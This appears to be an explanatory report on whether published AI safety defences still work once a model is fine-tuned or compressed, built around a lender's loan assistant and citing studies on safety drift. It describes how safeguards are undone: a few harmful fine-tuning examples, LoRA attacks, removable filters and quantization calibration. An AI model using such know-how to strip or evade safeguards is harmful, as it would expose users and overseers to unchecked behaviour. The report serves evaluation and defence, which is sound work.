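# Testing published AI safety defences on modified models before deployment

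## What is being tested, and why is a published result not enough?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Several developers let anyone download their models, and many organisations adapt them by training them further on their own data, compressing them to run on cheaper hardware, or both. Some also add a safety defence, which is any measure meant to reduce harmful behaviour. Papers also call this a "mitigation" or "safeguard". Researchers and vendors publish these defences with test results, but they have rarely tested the model that the organisation will run. Testing before deployment shows whether the defence works on the organisation's own version.

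Suppose a lender wants an assistant for its loan officers and takes ordinary steps to build one. It downloads an open model with eight billion adjustable numbers, trains it further on a few thousand of its own loan files, and compresses the result to 4 bits per number so that it fits on one modest graphics card. Someone on the team worries about harmful requests and adds a defence whose paper reports that the model refused over 90% of them. That figure comes from an experiment on a different model that involved no loan files, and nobody has yet measured anything about the lender's assistant.

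In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar real case, a credit-risk assistant given further training on 1,035 loan decisions. On general tests, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a seemingly tolerable drop. On hostile prompts about fair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that showed bias, for instance by citing sex or religion to justify a decision, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. This safeguard was already weak before the training. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that strong refusals averaged 42.6% before training on 5,000 booking-support message pairs and under 10% afterwards. Yet Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* that safety assessments typically cover only the original model, on the unstated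 assumption that its safety survives adaptation.

### Weights, and what changes them

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training means adjusting them. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, stored as a set of files. Anyone with access to those files can copy them, alter them and save the result as a different checkpoint.

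After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. In refusal training, the developer trains it further on examples of declining harmful requests and on people's preferences between answers, until it declines most harmful requests. The refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other abilities, so changing the weights can also change the refusals.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset for a task or domain, such as the lender's loan files. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular form that needs less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Suppose one block of weights, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as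 many as W. The model then computes with W + BA, so its behaviour can change even though W doesn't.

Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so the software rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, usually with a scaling factor shared by a small group of neighbouring weights. Going from 16 bits to four shrinks a model with eight billion weights from 16 gigabytes to a little over four.

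Pruning deletes weights, or whole blocks of them, that seem to contribute little. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student has its own weights, and it learns the teacher's refusals only to the extent that the training examples include them.

A modified model is one whose weights or numerical precision were changed after its developer tested it. Safety drift is a change in measured safety behaviour caused by a modification that was not meant to affect it. The lender has modified its model twice, and either modification could cause safety drift. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and distillation among the changes that can impair a model's safety.

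### Where defences act

Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library that gathers dozens of defences against drift and sorts them into four families, with filters outside the model as an extra layer. *HyperSafe* (2026) instead sorts defences into three families, according to whether they act during fine-tuning, on the weights afterwards, or while the model is generating text. These groupings matter to a deployer mainly because each family has its own requirements for use, which often rule out a defence before the deployer considers how well it works.

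Constrained fine-tuning changes the training run. Some methods remove the part of each update that would disturb the weights involved in safety, and others penalise the model for moving away from a trusted reference. The user needs the original model, the fine-tuning data and control of the run, and the run takes hours. A firm that bought a fine-tuned model from a supplier can't use these methods.

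Repair works on the finished weights, often with nothing more than addition and subtraction. The basic version needs the fine-tuned checkpoint in editable form and two reference checkpoints, one before and one after a round of safety training. The difference between the references approximates what safety training does to the weights, and the user adds a portion of it to the fine-tuned model:

repaired = fine-tuned + α × (safety-trained reference − base reference)

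This takes seconds, but the result depends on α, the strength of the patch. In a medical case that Seth and colleagues describe, the fine-tuned model refused 57.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test set. With α at 0.2, it refused 72.0%. In a separate run, a full-strength patch reduced refusals to 13.5%, which was worse than leaving the model unpatched. Anyone using a published value of α therefore needs to re-tune it on their own model.

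Unlearning further trains a finished model against a "forget set" of harmful material, with a "retain set" to protect its other abilities. The user needs editable weights and both datasets, so someone must be able to describe the harm in writing. This is easier for weapons chemistry than for the discriminatory reasoning a lender might worry about. Seth and colleagues warn that unlearning may suppress a behaviour without erasing it.

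Steering shifts a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while generating text, in a direction associated with refusing. The user needs data to calibrate the shift, typically matched sets of harmful and harmless prompts, and a serving setup that exposes the activations. Steering does not change the weights, so the protection lasts only while the steering software is running, and anyone who loads the same files without it gets the undefended model.

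An external filter is usually a guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or responses as safe or unsafe. Whoever deploys the filter needs no training data or editable weights, only control of the path between the person typing and the model. But because the filter is outside the model, anyone who has a copy of the model can trivially switch the filter off, as Casper and colleagues note.

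The lender has its data and its weights, so it can use any of the five families. Repair arithmetic normally runs on full-precision weights, so the lender would patch the model before compressing it. The 4-bit file it ships is therefore a new checkpoint that even its own engineers may not have tested.

### The parts of a safety claim

A figure such as "over 90% refusal" describes how a defence performed under particular test conditions. RepNoise, published by Rosati and colleagues in 2024, is a good example. It trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers drift toward random noise, which is meant to leave later training with little harmful information to build on. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the original RepNoise tests covered, and the lender's situation differs on every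 point.

| Part of the claim | RepNoise as published | The lender's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A defended version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | A different model with eight billion weights |
| Modification | Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful question-answer pairs, within a limited range of learning rates | LoRA on loan files, then 4-bit quantization |
| Threat | An attacker who has the weights and only fine-tunes them | An accident in the lender's own training, plus whatever users type |
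| Test prompts | Harmful questions from a public set called BeaverTails | Requests that loan officers or applicants might make |
| Judge | A trained classifier that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 | Not yet chosen |
| Metric | Share of harmful questions refused, and average harmfulness score | Refusals, plus wrongly declined legitimate requests |

Changing any line produces a new claim that nobody has tested. That claim may well be true, and RepNoise could do better on the lender's model than on Llama-2. But the published number isn't evidence about the new claim until someone checks, and there are reasons to think that each line matters.

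The result can also depend on how the model is modified. TAR, another defence from 2024, is meant to keep a model ignorant of bioweapons even after an attacker fine-tunes it. The TAR paper reports one attack run twice with the same settings, once on all the weights and once with LoRA. The LoRA version largely broke the defence, which a reader who knew only the result for all the weights could not have predicted.

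The threat line works like the rating on a safe. Qi and colleagues give the example of a TL-15 certificate, which covers an attack by an expert burglar with common tools for 15 minutes. The certificate is useful, but it does not cover longer attacks. Similarly, RepNoise's stated threat does not include pruning.

The choice of test prompts alone can determine whether a published result makes a model look safe. Seth and colleagues gave one medically fine-tuned model two well-known sets of harmful requests, and it refused 79.5% of one set and 22.1% of the other.

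The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether a response counts as harmful or as a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested an early TAR checkpoint on multiple-choice questions about bioweapons. When they scored it the standard way, by taking the letter the model rated most likely as its first word, it got about 25%, no better than guessing. When they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or another model read the full answers, the score rose above 45%. A later TAR checkpoint showed no such jump, so the name "TAR" alone doesn't identify which version was tested.

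The two common metrics are the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines, and the harmful-compliance rate, which is the share it fulfils (papers often call this the attack success rate). They needn't add up to 100%, because a model can also ramble without declining or fulfilling the request. A model that declines everything gets a perfect refusal rate but is useless, so testers also measure over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it looks harmful.

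A result depends on the test configuration, which is everything that defines the system under test, including the checkpoint, precision, the template that formats each prompt, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), sampling settings and filters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that quantization choices or a wrong chat template can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores. Transfer is the extent to which a result from one configuration holds in another.

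If every small update counted as a new configuration, no published result would ever apply, and nobody can re-test everything. Some changes are presumably harmless, but there's no agreed way to tell in advance which ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, concede that the field has no consensus on how large a change should trigger a fresh assessment. Guessing is unreliable, because even a small change can matter. With RepNoise, merely shuffling the attacker's training data differently was sometimes enough to undo the defence. New training data plus 4-bit rounding is a large enough change to clearly warrant a new test.

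### Accidents and attacks

The threat line can reflect a worry about accidents or a worry about adversaries. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces these to two professions, since safety engineers have mostly dealt with accidents and security engineers with adversaries. If one request in a million sets off a failure by chance, the risk is about one in a million, and a large enough sample of ordinary traffic can estimate it. That estimate doesn't apply to an adversary, who will send the request every time after finding it.

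In the average case, an ordinary user modifies a model, accidentally weakens its safety, and then deploys it, while in the worst case someone modifies a model in order to remove its safety.

A deployer usually faces the average case, in which any damage to the model's safety is accidental. The lender's engineers may cause such damage without noticing. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that they are deploying a model with reduced safety. So the first thing to measure is drift in safety on the kinds of request the assistant will get.

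An attacker can cause the worst case by altering the weights, which requires having them, or by writing manipulative prompts, which requires only a text box. A lender that keeps the weights on its own servers has mostly closed the first route, although thieves or disgruntled staff could still get at them. The second stays open for as long as the assistant has users, and some may try it without malicious intent. Qi, Huang and colleagues describe a grey area of people who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. The worst case, by either route, matters when the public can reach the product, when the firm ships weights to customers or onto devices, when clients can do their own fine-tuning, or when the firm works in a field where even one successful attack would be unacceptable.

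Testing a defence against deliberate attacks can't replace testing it against accidental damage, or vice versa. Rosati and colleagues attacked RepNoise with deliberately harmful training data, which leaves open what training on a few thousand ordinary loan files would do. A defence that determined attackers can break may still prevent many accidents. In their durability paper, Qi and colleagues count that as real progress, provided the authors are clear about which threat they improved on. A deployer who rejects every defence that some attacker has beaten is probably rejecting some useful ones.

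### Who counts as independent

A test of a defence is independent when someone other than the defence's author runs it, such as the deployer, a contractor or a public body.

This definition is looser than some people want. Brundage and colleagues don't count even a company's internal audit department as independent. They require that the lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company, that the audit firm not depend on any one client for much of its income (other fields have set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees), and that payment never depend on the findings. But they are writing about the companies that build the most capable closed models, whose assurances outsiders must take on trust, and they explicitly exclude firms that only deploy models. The lender mainly wants to find out something for itself, so the bias it needs to remove is that of the author, who chose the model, the prompts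 and the settings. If the lender later wants a regulator or its customers to rely on the result, the stricter standard seems more appropriate.

Each possible tester sees different things and wants different things. A defence's author knows the method best, including the settings that failed, but has never seen the lender's checkpoint and would like the method to look good. Lexsi Labs, where Seth and colleagues developed SafeTune, offers commercial licences for it, so their finance case is informative without being an independent test of their own tool. (They are open about its limits, among them that all their results come from one training recipe.)

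The deployer has better access than anyone else to the final checkpoint, training data, system prompt, filters and logs, but it also has a launch date to meet. Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams at AI developers coming under pressure to narrow a test's scope or sign off early, and a lender would probably face the same pressure.

A contractor has whatever access the contract allows and can compare one client's system with another's. The client also chooses and pays the contractor, which gives the contractor a reason to please the client. Even a flat fee doesn't fully remove that incentive, because the contractor may suspect that the next job depends on a favourable result.

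The British and American government institutes have nothing to sell, and their testing has found problems that developers fixed before release. But they work with the largest developers and are unlikely to have time for a mid-sized lender. The lender can use their published guidance, though the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its document mainly for capability tests and excluded safeguard testing from its scope.

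The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the original models, presents third-party assessment as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and bring in missing expertise, "where appropriate". Its members are the companies under assessment, so they have a stake in how that qualification is interpreted.

Brundage and colleagues ask whoever runs the test to verify that the system they evaluated matches the one in use, including its configuration. This is easy to get wrong. For example, a lender may send a contractor its full-precision checkpoint because that is the most convenient one to send. The contractor can then test it flawlessly, even though the lender's loan officers will never use that version of the model.

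## How does fine-tuning change a model's safety behaviour?

By the autumn of 2023, Meta had released its Llama models for anyone to download, and OpenAI was letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on data they uploaded. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested how fine-tuning affects a model's refusals. The tests included an attack in which ten training examples costing less than $0.20 were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the research, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024). The model would then write malware and hate speech on request.

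The team also fine-tuned on a standard set of everyday instructions and helpful answers, as a user with no bad intentions might. The set contained no harmful examples, but harmful compliance still rose. Other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of open models and when fine-tuning with LoRA. Research in 2026 is mostly about how large the effect is, which models it affects and whether it lasts.

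### How large the drift is

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* covers 100 models, including medical and legal models already in wide use and others fine-tuned under controlled conditions. Khan and colleagues found large changes in safety after harmless fine-tuning, and models frequently improved on one benchmark (a standard set of test prompts with a scoring method) but got worse on another.

Seth and colleagues show most clearly how drift varies. They fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, for a total of 16 model-dataset pairs, and averaged the refusal rate over seven benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the change in the average refusal rate in percentage points. Dolly is a public collection of general instructions and answers.

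| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused harmful requests less often than their originals, and the other showed no change. Maths training had little effect on any of the four original models, while training on Dolly lowered each one's refusal rate by at least 26 percentage points. The effect of code training varied by model. It barely changed Qwen3-4B's refusal rate but cut the smaller Llama's from 78.1% to 13.6%, so someone who had tested only the Qwen model would have concluded that code data is safe.

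These figures come from one run per pair, with one random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training examples). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.3 and 64.5 points, but we can't tell from this table whether maths damages Qwen3-4B more than code does. Every run also made a single pass through the data with the same LoRA settings. Seth and colleagues say the pattern may shift with longer training or full fine-tuning.

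### Does the drift last?

There's some evidence that longer training matters a great deal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models of one to eight billion weights on five harmless datasets. They tried four LoRA settings for each combination and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (full passes through the training data). They then put 1,840 harmful questions to the resulting 400 checkpoints and counted the answers that Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, classed as harmful.

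Safety generally got worse during the first two epochs and then improved. By the fifth epoch, both models with eight billion weights were back near their starting level. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, remained somewhat less safe on average, while Qwen3-4B ended up safer than it started. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 27.0% of the questions before fine-tuning and 8.5% at its most accurate checkpoint after maths training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 5.1% to 6.9% at the equivalent checkpoint.

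Seth and colleagues stopped fine-tuning after one epoch, within the period when the Canadian team found safety was worst. Their table may therefore show the models near their least safe, but it may not, because the two teams measured different things. A model can stop refusing and still give a harmless answer, which lowers the refusal rate without raising the number of harmful answers.

Task accuracy usually peaked at the last epoch, so a team that picks its checkpoint by accuracy will tend to pick one from after the recovery. If a team trains for only one epoch to save money, it won't have a checkpoint from that late in training.

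But the recovery isn't reliable. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, trained Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions. The harmful-compliance rate, as judged by Llama Guard 3, rose from 11.0% to 61.75% on one benchmark and from 9.5% to 47.5% on another. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and its harmfulness scores changed little.

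The amount of data might explain some of that disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on only 1,000 random Alpaca examples, the figure on the first benchmark rose to 26.25% instead of 61.75%. But the older Llama-3-8B showed the opposite pattern, with 36.75% after 1,000 examples and 23.75% after 10,000. The cleaning, the learning rate and the choice of test prompts could also matter, and none of these experiments separates their effects.

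The medical evidence is no easier to reconcile. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another patient's medication. They compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. This result is hard to compare with Seth and colleagues' medical results because the 14 models are finished products from several developers, some of whom may have added their own safety training. Instructions for a robot also differ greatly from the harmful questions usually used in safety tests.

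*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version that differs only in being fine-tuned on medical text. The medical version did worse on every safety measure. In 40 pairs of cases that tested whether a patient's demographic details swayed the model, the medical version gave biased judgments in 13 and the original in six. With so few pairs, that gap is suggestive at best, but the other measures point the same way.

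Most of these experiments used models with eight billion weights or fewer. The results are relevant to the lender from the previous section, whose model is that size, but they leave open how much fine-tuning changes the safety behaviour of larger models.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

One explanation is geometric. Treat all of a model's weights as a single long list of numbers, θ. Fine-tuning adjusts θ to make the answers in the training set as probable as possible:

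maximise Σ log p(answer | prompt; θ)

Fine-tuning minimises a loss summed over the training examples. If none of those examples involves declining a harmful request, no term in the loss rewards the model for continuing to decline.

Now suppose that refusal training had worked by shifting the weights along a fairly small number of directions, out of the billions available. Researchers call the space that these directions span a safety subspace. Write S for a matrix whose columns are those directions (each of length one and at right angles to the others), and Δ for the total change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. The part of Δ that falls inside the safety subspace is

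SSᵀΔ

The model learns its task and keeps its refusals when fine-tuning barely changes the weights along the safety directions. If the task data does cause changes along those directions, nothing in the training objective counteracts them, and they overwrite the effects of refusal training. Broad data would be more likely to cause this than narrow data, which would fit the difference between the Dolly and maths datasets.

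Some measurements support this account. Seth and colleagues cite work that found a "refusal direction" in the model's activations. As fine-tuning degrades this direction, the model refuses less often. The damage seems to occur mainly in the later layers. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a study of guard models, found that harmless fine-tuning barely disturbed the early layers and that the drift was concentrated in roughly the last third of the network. Seth and colleagues also traced the problem in their credit-risk assistant mainly to the later layers.

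Several published defences do something like subtracting SSᵀΔ from the update and keeping the rest. That would be enough if the account were right, but the subspace may also hold changes the user wants. Ponkshe and colleagues, in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), found that updates for safety and updates for capability can't be separated in this way. If so, subtracting SSᵀΔ would also delete some of what the model had just learned.

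*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) contains a similar finding about training data. The method tries to choose examples that teach a task without side effects. On medical data, most of the examples that would have raised the model's exam score also pushed on the directions that affected its truthfulness. The method limited the loss of truthfulness, but only by giving up some medical accuracy. (Truthfulness isn't refusal, so this is indirect evidence.)

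Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a defence built on the subspace idea, and found that its effect on task accuracy depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B reached 74.1% on science questions with ordinary LoRA and at most 69.9% with SafeLoRA. On Qwen3-4B, SafeLoRA improved both maths accuracy and safety. So the objection looks right for some models, but it seems too early to say it holds for all.

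After fine-tuning, a model might answer a harmful request because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which was happening by examining the internals of Llama-3-8B.

They first needed a way to measure each. They fed the model 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, and took the difference between the two averages. That difference is a direction that tracks whether the model registers a prompt as harmful. They then took harmful prompts paired with two answers, one compliant and one a refusal, and subtracted the average activations for the refusals from those for the compliant answers:

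v = average(compliant answers) − average(refusals)

This second direction, v, tracks how inclined the model is to comply. In the middle layers the two directions were nearly at right angles, so either could change without the other.

After the model was fine-tuned on harmless data, it was measured again with a new set of harmful prompts. The reading for harm barely changed, while the one for compliance rose sharply. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate clusters in the model's activations. The model could apparently still tell them apart, but had become more willing to answer both.

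This correlation could have another cause, so the next experiment, which varied the training data, is more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues scored every training example by how far its answer would move the model along v from where it already was. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3-8B on different sets of 1,000 Alpaca examples. The original model complied with 12.75% of harmful requests on one benchmark. Training on 1,000 random examples raised this to 36.75%, and training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised it to 63.75%. Training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples reduced it to 1.5%.

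The risky examples in Dolly tended to have long answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests to brainstorm or to give the model's views on parenting. The low-risk ones asked for a classification or a fact from a supplied paragraph. Some of the supposedly harmless data was also mildly harmful. One high-risk example explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a light bulb to get out of school.

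Wang and colleagues describe a related process that depends on which of the model's behaviours the training changes. Suppose the training data pairs a harmless but alarming-sounding prompt, which the original model would refuse, with a helpful answer. The model then has to learn to answer where it used to refuse, and it may start answering harmful requests too. Ordinary instructions seldom trigger a refusal, so training on them does little to teach the model to stop refusing. That would explain why clean Alpaca data had almost no effect in their tests.

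It fits less well with the large drift that Zhang and colleagues got from Alpaca, unless the examples that Wang and colleagues left out of their version caused much of that drift. But both teams agree that compliance is what changes. Their account is also compatible with the geometric one, since a greater tendency to comply has to be stored somewhere in the weights.

None of these explanations predicts that safety should recover after the second epoch. If task training simply overwrote the safety directions, more training should cause further damage, or at least not repair it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the mechanism behind the recovery isn't yet clear. Until someone explains it, a deployer has no good way to know whether a particular training run will show the same recovery.

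### Predicting drift from the training data

The lender would like to know before training whether its loan files will make the model less safe. It should check them for harmful examples, since ten were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, but finding none is only weak evidence that the files are safe. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard to rank the Dolly examples and trained Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 it rated least harmful. The model's harmful-compliance rate on one benchmark reached 66.75%, compared with 37.0% after training on 1,000 random examples. On Dolly, the ranking also did worse than random selection for the other two models they tested, though on Alpaca it usually helped. A filter that looks for harmful content can't reliably detect examples that make a model more compliant.

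The format of the data is more informative. Long, open-ended answers are a warning sign, and short answers to closed questions are mildly reassuring. Another warning sign is a training set full of prompts that the original model declines. The lender can check for this in an afternoon by running the original model on the prompts. This could matter for files about fraud or money laundering, where legitimate questions resemble criminal ones. It's only a warning, though, because Wang and colleagues found that some datasets with very high initial refusal rates caused little drift. Personal details in the data are also a risk. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, drift was worst when the booking messages still contained them.

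Loan decisions are close to a classification task, so fine-tuning a model on them would probably have a modest effect. In the credit-risk case that Seth and colleagues studied, scores on general tests did drop only slightly. But fine-tuning also damaged the model's behaviour on fair lending, which a lender would care about most and could not have predicted from the task's format.

A team that checks only how well a fine-tuned model does its job can miss a loss of safety. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a clinical assistant, its score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* likewise reports that changes in safety across nine languages were unrelated to general capability scores.

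Only a test on the fine-tuned checkpoint itself can show how far its safety behaviour has drifted, and in which direction on a particular benchmark. For example, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

The lender also needs to run the same test on the original model, because a refusal rate of 70% after fine-tuning could be a steep fall or a slight gain. Safety can change a lot between epochs, so the result applies only to the checkpoint tested. If the lender tests the model after epoch three but ships the epoch five version because it scores better on loan files, the earlier result doesn't cover the version it ships.

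## How does compression change a model's safety behaviour?

The lender's fine-tuned checkpoint stores each weight in 16 bits, and the version its loan officers will use stores each weight in 4. This compression changes almost every weight in the model, though it can look like a minor packaging step because it usually needs no new training data from the lender. The size of the change depends on settings that engineers often leave at their defaults.

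### How rounding works

The simplest method rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size s:

w ≈ s · round(w/s)

With a step of 0.25, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.25, because 0.37/0.25 is 1.48, which rounds to 1. The file stores the 1 for that weight, and stores the step once for each group of neighbouring weights, often 128.

The largest weight in the group sets the step. Four bits can hold the whole numbers from −8 to 7, so if the largest weight is 1.75, the step is 1.75/7, or 0.25. With eight bits the whole numbers go up to 127, so the step shrinks to about 0.014 and 0.37 becomes 0.372. This is why 8-bit compression usually changes the weights much less. One unusually large weight makes the step larger, so the other weights in its group are stored less precisely. In the 4-bit group above, every weight between −0.125 and 0.125 becomes zero.

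Three formats that a deployer is likely to meet improve on plain rounding:

- **GGUF** is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It offers a ladder of precisions with names like Q8_0 (eight bits) and Q4_K_M (about four). The versions with a K in the name, the K-quants, use small blocks of weights with their own scales, and some give more bits to the more sensitive parts of the model.
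- **AWQ** (activation-aware weight quantization) runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most to its output, then rescales them before rounding so that they lose less.
- **GPTQ** also uses sample text. It rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those it hasn't reached yet to make up for the error so far.

According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), GPTQ, AWQ and the K-quants all lose less accuracy than plain rounding at the same number of bits.

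The sample text is called calibration data. For GPTQ, a typical choice is 128 passages from Wikipedia. The method then tries to keep each layer's output on those passages close to what it was before, which means minimising

‖WX − Q(W)X‖²

where W is the layer's original weights, Q(W) the rounded ones, and X the activations that the passages produce. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, point out that an objective of this kind takes no account of safety behaviour. A weight that matters mainly when the model declines a harmful request would look unimportant on a page of Wikipedia.

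Some methods also train the model on the calibration data while compressing it, which makes the choice of data matter a great deal. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat to four bits with one such method, AQLM. The original model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. The compressed version complied with 18.5% after calibration on ten harmless conversations and 77.4% after calibration on ten harmful ones. A firm that downloads a compressed model may be unable to find out which data its maker used.

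### Hidden danger

People often check whether a compressed model still writes well and answers correctly, but test its safety later or not at all. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether these quality checks can stand in for safety tests.

The June 2026 study covers 51 combinations of model and format. It uses six models from four families, the largest with about seven billion weights. Kadadekar tested them across seven GGUF precision levels and added five AWQ and six GPTQ checkpoints, all at four bits. Each combination answered one set of prompts for quality and another for safety, including refusal of harmful requests. The main quality score, BERTScore, measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

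Kadadekar labels a combination "hidden danger" if quality stays within 2 points of the baseline, or improves, while the refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Nine combinations met that definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints. The worst was Llama-3.2-1B in GPTQ format, whose quality score rose by 8.49 points while its refusal rate fell by 68.18. Anyone looking only at quality would have concluded that compression had improved the model. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B got worse on both measures, which is less dangerous because a quality check would catch it.

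| Format | Approximate bits | Compressed versions | Hidden danger | Largest change in refusal rate, by the judge's count (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.18 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 1 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.36 |

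The last column comes from a judge model's labels. The 68.18 comes from a separate count, apparently based on typical refusal phrases. The two measures can differ a lot. By the judge's labels, the 3-bit GGUF case wouldn't reach the 10-point threshold, but the large AWQ and GPTQ losses appear in both measures.

The number of bits was a poor guide to how much compression damaged a model's safety behaviour. At eight bits, no version moved by more than 2.60 points. At four bits, some AWQ and GPTQ versions lost more than 50 points, while the GGUF versions moved about as little as the eight-bit ones. One of the six four-bit GGUF versions still failed Kadadekar's overall safety checks.

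It's less clear that the formats themselves caused the difference. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in others, and the GGUF measurements came from earlier work. Compression doesn't normally improve a model's answers by 8 points, so something besides the rounding may have changed, such as the way the software formatted the prompts. A deployer who switches format usually switches software too and would get the combined effect, but we can't tell from the table how much of it is due to AWQ or GPTQ.

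The study's other limits are that it has one author and provides no direct evidence about models much larger than seven billion weights. AI models judged the answers. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and none of the dangerous combinations changed category, but both judges could make the same mistakes. The comparison also seems to have included no 16-bit version of two of the six models, so their baseline was already compressed.

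Kadadekar also looked for a quick internal check that could replace safety testing and didn't find one. In every version examined, including those that had largely stopped refusing, compression barely changed the "refusal direction" that weakens during fine-tuning. The wording of the refusals was more informative, because versions that refused less often also tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A score built from such signs flagged every dangerous combination, but Kadadekar set its thresholds on the same data, so it would need recalibrating for any other set of models.

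### Why other studies found less harm

Several teams have compressed models to four bits and seen little change in safety. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated answers to 1,067 sensitive questions. They judged 90.59% of the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B's answers safe, and 90.75% when the model was compressed to four bits with a method called QUIK. At two bits, with a different method, the figure was 78.81%, and many more of the answers were gibberish.

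*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested five compression methods on three models with seven or eight billion weights. Gemma-7B produced nonsense when compressed with SmoothQuant. In all the other pairings, compliance with harmful requests on two English test sets changed by less than 3 points. The models were less stable in other languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe answers to harmful requests in Arabic fell from 31.9% to 24.7% after compression with AWQ and to 15.3% with GPTQ. A lender that tested only in English would miss this drop, and some of its applicants may well write in another language.

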